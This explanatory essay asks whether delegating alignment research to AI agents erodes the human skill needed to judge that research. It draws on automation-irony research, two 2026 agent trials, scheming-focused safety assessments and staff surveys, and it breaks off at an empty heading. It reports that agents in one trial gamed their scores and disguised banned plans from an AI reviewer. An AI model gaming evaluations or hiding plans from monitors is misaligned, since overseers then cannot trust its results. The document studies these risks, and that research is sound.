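# Erosion of human evaluative skill as alignment research is delegated to AI

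## Why handing research to AI could weaken the people who must judge it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check whether they do. The field is small. About 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and about six times as many did by 2025, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), an article in the online AI publication Transformer. These researchers now delegate part of their work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and running an experiment, with little human input. AI companies intend to delegate much more.

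When AI does alignment research, people still need evaluative skill, the ability to tell whether the research is sound without relying on the AI that produced it. Engineers and psychologists have warned since at least the 1980s that people who hand a skilled task to a machine can lose the skill, and then fail to spot a fault or step in when needed. Delegating alignment research raises the same worry, and the stakes are higher because the work includes checking whether powerful AI systems are safe to release.

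### One experiment in five steps

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten similar problems, one of which was to find out whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. They define deception as a model under pressure stating something it "privately knows to be false".

The work starts with an idea, for instance to train the model on conversations in which the honest answer is the unwelcome one. Then comes the code, a program that builds the training data and trains the model on them. Then the run, for which Chen and colleagues allow roughly 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The analysis compares the model before and after on several benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a scoring rule. For each benchmark they compute the share of the possible improvement that the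 method achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum score of 1 has closed half the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is one third but the geometric mean is zero, so a method cannot score well by improving on only some of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also discard any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

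The researcher wants to know whether the model is less deceptive, including in situations that nobody tested, but higher scores mean only that it does better on some tests of deception. Scores can also rise for the wrong reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues found and removed a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was under evaluation. To guard against misleading gains, Chen and colleagues keep one benchmark hidden from the agents and put the trained model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Somebody still had to choose those tests and decide how much weight to give a good result.

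### Why developers want to hand the work over

Anthropic's reason for automating safety research is that it would let the research "keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), point to a shortage of people. They write that the field has far more promising directions than researchers, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer ones that need human judgement more. Agents can also cost less than people. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to their human researchers.

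In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, starts from a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI. He argues that safety work will fall behind if it stays tied to humans, who are slow and few. He therefore wants developers to aim for an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts. He sees this as an easier target than a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because anyone able to build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. He thinks it is probably the faster route too.

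Proposals to delegate alignment research to AI do so in stages, starting with easy, checkable tasks and moving to harder ones as trust grows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by UK AI Security Institute researchers who doubt that the plan is safe, describes the intended steps. Developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and probe models for faults, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of their own. They then use the agents to gather evidence about the safety of the next generation, which takes over more of the research, and the process repeats. When agents outperform humans at every relevant task, they get primary responsibility for the research.

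People's role changes as AI agents take on more of the research. Early on, people set the targets, judge whether a result holds outside the experiment, and assemble the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. Later, the agents invent new metrics and whole approaches, and increasingly write the assessment too. People then review the work, steer it and allocate resources, much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant.

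Carlsmith ranks research tasks by how easily people can check them. The easiest are those scored by a numerical metric. Ordinary empirical science is harder to grade, but experiments correct it. The hardest is what he calls conceptual research, such as an overall strategy or the case that a system is safe. People can't test this work when they have to make the decision, so they can only think about it and argue. He wants AI to do a lot of empirical work before anyone relies on it for conceptual work, partly because the empirical work could yield better ways of checking. He distinguishes delegating these tasks from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in the quality or safety of the research, because an AI as good as the best experts could still work under human review.

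### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, such as judging a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, from process-focused evaluation, such as looking at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. He observes that most real judgements mix the two. A detective might believe Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, and also because he doubts that Bob could invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

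Judging the process behind AI-produced research means asking what sort of system did the work. Researchers can study how the system behaves in many settings, or look inside it for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith also suggests training an AI on the easiest problems, checking whether it does well on somewhat harder ones, and taking that as evidence of how it does on problems too hard for people to check. This could spare people from judging every output, but it still needs people who can grade the easier problems correctly. If their skill at that declines, the inference about the hard problems becomes less reliable.

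### The argument in four premises

The worry that delegation will leave people unable to judge the research rests on four claims:

1. People will have to make the hardest judgements late in the process, after AI has taken over most of the work.
2. Evaluative skill grows out of hands-on skill, the ability to do the research task oneself.
3. Delegation removes the practice that builds hands-on skill and keeps it up.
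4. Nothing else replaces that practice in time.

If all of these premises hold, researchers will be least able to judge the AI's research when the most depends on their judgement. Anyone who rejects one of the premises can also reject the conclusion, and evidence could count for or against each one.

Hard tasks come late almost by design, but it is unclear whether people will be the ones to judge them and how badly they will struggle. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the overall safety assessment is among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Leike expects less trouble, since developers need only build a system as good as themselves at alignment research and will be able to follow its work because "it's our domain of expertise after all". To test the premise that people face harder judgements later, a developer could record who decided what at each stage and ask independent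 experts to grade the decisions blind. Growing disagreement among the graders as delegation advanced would support it. If a developer handed off the research completely, the only late human judgement would be the decision to hand off, which might be the hardest.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people learn to judge research by doing it. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, treats execution and judgement as separate. He expects AI to take over technical execution quickly while people go on deciding whether a precise research question captures the concern behind it, and he advises the field to stop funding implementation capacity. If judgement grows out of implementation, following that advice would remove the training that future judges need. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers either to run experiments or only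 to review them, then later giving everyone the same verified papers with errors deliberately added. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related test, which uses tasks that specialists can grade easily and non-specialists cannot, to measure how much different forms of help improve the non-specialists' grading.

Delegating research to AI plainly takes away practice at coding, but it could increase practice at judging. Leike writes that decisions of research taste fill only a very small part of his team's working time, and a researcher freed from engineering might make ten such decisions where she used to make one. How much she learns from them would depend on whether she finds out when she is wrong. Time logs and repeated measurements of how well people do the task without the AI tool would help show how delegation affects practice and skill.

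On replacement, the history of earlier tools is somewhat reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper adds that a calculator, unlike generative AI, leaves the composition of thought to the person, but it calls the idea that this difference matters a hypothesis with limited support. Calculators also had a school system around them, and alignment research has little time to build one. The researchers whom Chen and colleagues recruited as experienced had 2.5 years in AI safety on average, so a newcomer who started in late 2026 would have that much experience in 2029. Lermen (2026) cites a forecast by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of a fully automated research system by 2028. The forecast may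 be wrong, and training may go faster than it used to. Testing this premise would mean comparing how fast people gain or lose the skill with how fast the work moves to AI.

### The case for thinking people will manage

People often judge work they could not do themselves. Editors improve novels they could not have written, and a funding body need not be able to run the laboratories it pays for. Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks humans could solve alignment unaided already assumes that humans can recognise a solution. But he notes that people usually have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to get the answer right, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

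Checking work can also be much easier than producing it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that others can follow in an afternoon, and a program either passes a well-made test or fails it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for what they call crisp tasks, in which experts reliably agree on the answer. It also holds for some loosely defined tasks. Nearly everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding.

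AI can also help reviewers. It can split a hard question into smaller ones, or two AIs can argue opposite sides before a human judge. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Carlsmith proposes testing such help by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether assistance lets those people catch them. He doubts that such help can scale indefinitely. For example, he thinks a large team of average online crowd workers would be badly placed to assess new work in string theory, however finely the task is divided and however many AI debates they hear.

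Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much skill an assisted reviewer still needs, which nobody has measured for alignment research. Some decline in researchers' skill does no harm if reviewers need only a little, but the four premises matter a great deal if reviewers need close to what a working researcher has now.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, challenged the hopeful view that judging is the easier job left over when the harder one is gone. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a short paper about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The main ones are monitoring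 the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after months of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. He takes control only when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

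Knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. They will not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators ran the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

She next notes that a manual operator keeps in his head a running set of predictions and decisions about what the process is doing. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this picture. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have it and has to act on minimal information.

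Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be relied on just to watch an automated system and call for help when needed. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, so the system needs an alarm, and then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" for a deeper reason. The company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, who therefore cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the human should accept or reject them.

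As remedies, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. Where a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

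Bainbridge supported parts of her argument with other people's experiments but reported none of her own. In a 2017 tribute with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her by late 2016 and judged the problems still unresolved. He also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored an automated one. This supports a link between doing a task and noticing failures, but it concerns involvement at that moment and is weak evidence about skill built over years.

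Not all of this carries over to research. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a reviewer with a week to read a paper is better off than an operator with a minute to save a plant. Her account of knowledge fits research more closely, because research knowledge also depends on years of use and feedback. Researchers are worse placed than operators in one respect, because a plant failure eventually becomes obvious, while a flawed safety assessment can look exactly like a sound one until someone relies on it.

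### Four different failures

The argument so far has not distinguished between several ways a person can fail when working with a machine. These failures have different causes, and fixing one may not help with another.

| Failure | What happens | Example in alignment research | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A person loses a skill she once had, through lack of practice | A senior researcher who has not debugged a training run for two years no longer sees that a result is too good | Regular hands-on work |
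| Failure to acquire skill | A person never gains the skill, because a machine did the work through which people used to learn it | A new researcher has only ever reviewed experiments that agents ran | Doing the work by hand during training, with feedback |
| Automation bias | A person follows the machine's output, and misses what it fails to flag, even with other evidence at hand | A reviewer sees an odd result in the data and lets it pass because the AI's summary does not mention it | Forming a view before seeing the machine's; tests with seeded errors |
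| Loss of track of the current situation | A capable person does not know what the system has been doing | An expert must rule on a project after agents have made several hundred undocumented choices | Staying involved during the project; records and time to catch up |

The four also show up differently when researchers are tested without the AI tool. Researchers who do badly may have lost the skill or never had it, and only their earlier scores can show which. A reviewer with automation bias may do well, because she has no tool to defer to. An expert who has lost track of a project does poorly on it but recovers after a few days with the files. More hands-on practice would do little for the biased reviewer or the expert, so a developer that offered it as the general remedy could have skilled reviewers who still approve bad work.

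## Two trials of AI agents doing research, and who judged the results

In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers published trials in which AI agents, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on AI research for days at a time. In one trial, the agents beat ideas from experienced people, as judged by a scoring method the researchers had set before the agents started. In the other, the agents wrote two papers, and the specialists asked to read them rejected both.

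### Ten problems with a score attached

Chen and colleagues' deception experiment was one of ten, each on a different alignment failure (a kind of misbehaviour that alignment research tries to remove). They chose widely studied failures that a model in public use could plausibly show. For each failure, the table gives the share of the possible improvement that the agents' best method achieved on the benchmarks whose scores the agents were trying to raise.

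| Alignment failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
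| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results on a shared forum and leaderboard. Each of the five repeatedly picked a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and trained a small open model on data it had assembled. It had to finish the paper before it saw the method's results, so that it could not make up a justification afterwards. Other AI systems compared the code with the paper and blocked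 shortcuts such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a more capable model.

The agent that devised the winning method for deception was training a model that knew Canberra is the capital of Australia, but could give way if the user offered a $200 tip for a different answer. The agent collected the model's own answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also built pairs of passages that differed only in whether a stated fact was true or false, and trained the model to continue the true passage and correct the false one. Without these pairs, the model might have learned to contradict whatever a user added. The best human idea for deception used the same core mechanism, but concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given way.

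For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which the agents could not see. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. Last, they ran the simulated conversations, which they call behavioural audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a new scenario each time, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and graded its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure at every length. The audits are the least affected by selection of these tests, because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further.

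To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities.

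Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while the people submitted a proposal they could not revise. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scoring had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would overstate the method's true quality by about 8 points on average. An error of that size could not explain the lead on jailbreaks, but it would account for a good part of the lead on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at the leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

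They also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. The agents began from one of the human proposals in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets reached similar scores, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents were choosing a training method for a fixed target, so the experiment did not test whether they could have chosen the target themselves.

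### What people had already decided

Before any agent started work, Chen and colleagues had made a series of judgements about what would count as success:

- They chose the ten failures. An alignment failure that nobody has built a benchmark for could not be on the list.
- They defined each failure narrowly. A model that lies under pressure and one that lies because a user told it to are both deceptive, but the causes differ, and a cure for one may not cure the other. They studied lying under pressure.
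- They decided which benchmarks were sound. For each candidate they read about 25 questions and 25 model answers, checking that the official answers were right and that a bad response showed the misbehaviour rather than confusion about the task.
- They picked the models to train, preferring those with the most room to improve.
- They chose which benchmark to hide. It had to probe the same cause as the visible ones, but with material from a different source or set of scenarios.
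- They set the amount of damage to a model's general abilities that they would tolerate.
- They wrote the rules on cheating, the instructions for the audits, and the scale on which the auditor graded.

Some of these choices clearly affected the outcome. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalise. The limit on damage also mattered. A method failed only if the model's score on a general test fell so far that its margin of error no longer overlapped the untrained model's. With tests of this size, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Every winning method made its model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of the ten cases, and all of them passed. Chen and colleagues explain that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged, which a reader who saw only the passes would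 not know.

An AI monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. In ten attempts, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

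They describe the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods on a scale people cannot match, and people refine what the agents find. This still requires human evaluative skill, much of it before the agents run. The trial did not measure how well people used that skill or how they had acquired it.

### Two research questions without a score

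*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of agents on research that no automatic score can grade. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked people who had written the original paper to review the agent's work, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the findings because the papers were not yet public.

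They had considered using anonymous conference reviewers but thought them too unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Researchers who have spent months on a question can judge an answer to it in more detail.

One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether people can split a persona into separate traits, and measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from their training data, and nobody notices because the correct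 answers arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, separate credit for running experiments, and web access, and could get other AI systems to review its drafts. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People intervened to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

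The research went wrong early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches, gave up on all six within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model does not improve an alarm. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original researchers' first attempts, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when they failed. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed the claim. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

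The persona paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, reviewing the persona paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, reviewing the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work.

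### Which flaws took a specialist to see

Kirgis and colleagues did not sort the flaws by how much knowledge it took to find them, but the published reviews allow a rough sorting. Any careful reader could have seen that both papers ran past the nine-page limit, that the prose was dense, and that the persona paper had no charts of results in its main text. AI reviewers also found several deeper problems. An AI reviewer of the persona paper noted that the agent had picked its five traits by hand and that they made an unusually easy case. An AI reviewer of the alarm paper pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish that nothing works.

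Other criticisms required experience working on the question. The alarm paper also recommended its own detector, which used only the model's predictions, as an improvement on the best existing ones. Nguyen saw that the main text and the appendix described two different procedures. He recognised one as a method that other researchers had already published and the other as part of a second published method, so the paper's main positive contribution was not new. He also knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tried do not help, which made the negative finding unsurprising as well as overstated.

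Africa relied on similar experience. The agent had trained models on small sets of examples and reported that they did not go on to misbehave more widely. Africa knew that such misbehaviour is hard to produce at all, and thought the small training sets largely explained why it had not appeared. A newcomer might have accepted the result as a discovery about the models. He also noticed that the paper lacked a control model trained on ordinary instructions, which is needed to tell whether the trained traits are special. The same knowledge let him see some merit in the paper. One of its smaller findings was that a model can pick up the style of a misaligned model without acting like one, and as far as he knew, no published work had yet shown this.

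Specialists were also better at ranking the flaws, and anyone deciding whether to trust a result has to know which flaws are fatal. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' final AI reviews broadly agreed with the human ones on many of the limitations. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

The trial is small, and its design favours the human reviewers in some ways. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions by their own methods, and they are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon enter a runaway process of self-improvement, and they say this could have affected the design. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not simply report failure, which may also have pushed them towards negative results. To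 check whether the software around the model explained the results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own system. That agent found a dataset with a real shift in it, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so the result is best read as a finding about the agents of mid-2026.

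### One estimate from many pieces of evidence

In both trials, someone or something could judge whether the work was good. Bowkis and colleagues consider research where this may not be possible. They focus on the overall safety assessment at each stage of delegation, which is an estimate of whether the next AI system is scheming. The assessment could be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. To be useful, it has to be calibrated, meaning that out of many such estimates made with 95% confidence, about 95 in 100 would turn out right.

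Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail on two of the tasks behind such an estimate, both of which lack clear criteria. One is deciding what a test shows. Researchers cannot release a powerful system into a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models that they have deliberately made misbehave. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they used are substitutes of this kind.

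The other task is to combine evidence whose errors may be linked. Suppose researchers start out thinking a system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend entirely on one shared assumption, they count as a single paper, and the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the system is scheming. Every paper could be correct as far as it goes and the overall assessment could still be badly wrong. Somebody has to notice the shared assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of these links will be unknown.

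Bowkis and colleagues' evidence that people judge such things badly is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later results expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because an over-optimistic assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The aether example shows that a whole field can be confidently wrong, but to say how serious the problem is, they would need to know how often today's alignment researchers are wrong about safety evidence.

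### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-produced research may be harder to find. They give four reasons in their abstract and add a fifth, the volume of work, in their introduction.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. This tends to remove the errors that human graders notice and leave the ones they miss, so an AI's report that passes review is weaker evidence than the same report from a person. Chen and colleagues saw agents shape their descriptions to get past a reviewer, but the reviewer was an AI, and the agents did this within a single run instead of learning it over many rounds of training.

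Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which tips off the model under test. The flaws in the two rejected papers were mostly familiar, such as convenient examples and sweeping conclusions from a few failures, and the reviewers found them without much trouble. This is mild evidence that current agents' mistakes are not very strange. But the reviewers may have missed other errors, and Kirgis and colleagues had not planted known errors to test for this.

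A third possibility is that the alignment of much more capable systems will rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, in which case no amount of practice would enable human reviewers to judge them. Neither trial bears on this possibility.

The last reason in the abstract is that copies of one model share their training and so may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy followed one earlier approach, and that 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. On jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 attempts. They attributed the agents' preference for one approach to the dominant literature, which people also read. Human researchers might have converged too, but the trial had no human group for comparison.

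The volume of research makes all of this worse. Chen and colleagues say their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so each came with a short paper. Reviewers who have to get through a lot of work quickly are likely to miss more of its flaws.

A reviewer who knows the field well will have fewer blind spots that agents can learn to exploit in training, and a better chance of seeing that ten papers share an assumption. But someone who has spent a year reading agents' work may recognise their strange mistakes sooner than someone who has spent ten years running her own experiments. If so, this part of evaluative skill comes from reviewing and does not depend on hands-on work.

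Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could improve human judgement by selecting and training judges, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, or having experts deliberate in a structured way. They expect such measures to fall short because human judgement is "fundamentally limited", and they look instead to better ways of splitting up hard questions. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few informative results, partly so that reviewers can keep up with the field.

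They do not consider that people's judgement might get worse because agents have taken over the work. In their model, the agents improve with every generation and people's role changes, while people's ability to fill that role stays at roughly the level that training can achieve. Allowing for a decline would strengthen their conclusion, because reviewers would have a little less skill at each safety assessment than at the one before, at the stage when the research is hardest to judge.

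### What success on benchmarks says about the rest

The two trials seem to show that success on measurable tasks is weak evidence of who can judge unmeasurable ones. The same model raised the scores on all ten alignment failures and then failed to write one acceptable paper on an open question. But the trials also differed in ways other than whether the task had a score. One used five agents that shared results, and the other used a single main agent. The subjects were different, and the standard was lower in the first trial, because beating a one-off proposal is easier than satisfying a leading conference. A better comparison would give the same agents one research problem twice, once with a trusted score and once without.

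The first trial supports the inference for a simpler reason. Methods won or lost on their benchmark scores, so the agents did not have to judge whether a result was good research, and the people did not have to judge the methods one by one. A high score is therefore not evidence of how well either would judge research without the benchmark. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

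The best reply is that researchers keep turning unmeasurable tasks into measurable ones. For example, they built a usable test of honesty, which seems to need human judgement, by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. Agents could then improve the score, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also went beyond fixed benchmarks in an early study, where they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and used AI-run audits as the score. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

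The second trial also offers the reply some support. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the specialists found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. If AI reviewers mainly lack a sense of which flaws matter most, developers might be able to train them to rank flaws, and people would then need to check the reviewers only occasionally.

Kirgis and colleagues recognize that both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good as one that could tell good work from bad. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Before relying on AI reviewers, a developer would need to test them on both sound and flawed papers, and would need people who could tell which were which.

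Benchmarks have a similar limit. People who can recognise a bad test have to build or approve each one, and nobody can calibrate a benchmark for the overall safety assessment against real outcomes before the first dangerous release. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own metrics eventually, and warn that a hidden flaw in one would spread to all the research that optimises for it. The reply therefore gives good reason to expect people to make fewer judgements, but much less reason to think the remaining ones will be easy, and people will have had less practice by then.

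The specialists in the second trial had learned to judge their questions by working on them for months. This fits the claim that evaluative skill grows out of hands-on skill, but Kirgis and colleagues chose only reviewers who had done that work, so there was no one to compare them with. They have released the agent's persona paper and Africa's review, so anyone could now give the paper to researchers who know the field only from reading and reviewing, and count how many of Africa's objections they raise.

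## What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own skills

The two trials of 2026 tested what AI agents can do but did not track whether the people around them were getting better or worse at judging the work. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. The available evidence is testimony from people who use agents every day.

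In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, a tool through which its AI model Claude edits files and runs commands. It published the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025).

### More use, longer runs, fewer interruptions

The first two rows of the table come from the survey, in which staff had to remember what they were doing a year earlier. The rest come from the transcripts.

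| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily work involving Claude | 28% (August 2024) | 59% |
| Gain in productivity from using Claude | 20% (August 2024) | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 (February 2025) | 3.8 |
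| Sessions that involved building new features | 14.3% (February 2025) | 36.9% |
| Sessions that involved designing or planning code | 1.0% (February 2025) | 9.9% |

Over six months, Claude began taking about twice as many actions in a row, on somewhat harder tasks, while people intervened a third less often. The model may have improved, users may have learned to give better instructions, and people may have been checking less. Message counts cannot separate these explanations.

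Most staff still supervised AI closely. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though some took the phrase to mean work that needs no checking and others took it to mean work that needs only a light check. Staff tended to hand over tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to verify, and to keep design decisions and anything that required taste. They also said this boundary was moving, which is consistent with the rise in planning sessions.

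One engineer compared growing trust in AI to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and now for the daily commute, on the assumption that the app has checked every option. Delegation expands in stages this way without anyone deciding to start a new one. A driver who ends up in the wrong place finds out quickly, whereas a researcher may not find out for months that an analysis was wrong.

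Some of this use did not reduce anyone's practice. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Anthropic's Alignment & Safety team used 7.5% of its sessions to build visual interfaces, often to display its data, and few alignment researchers would consider building interfaces their core skill. But the study sorts sessions by type of coding task, so it does not show how much research judgement the team was delegating.

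### The paradox of supervision

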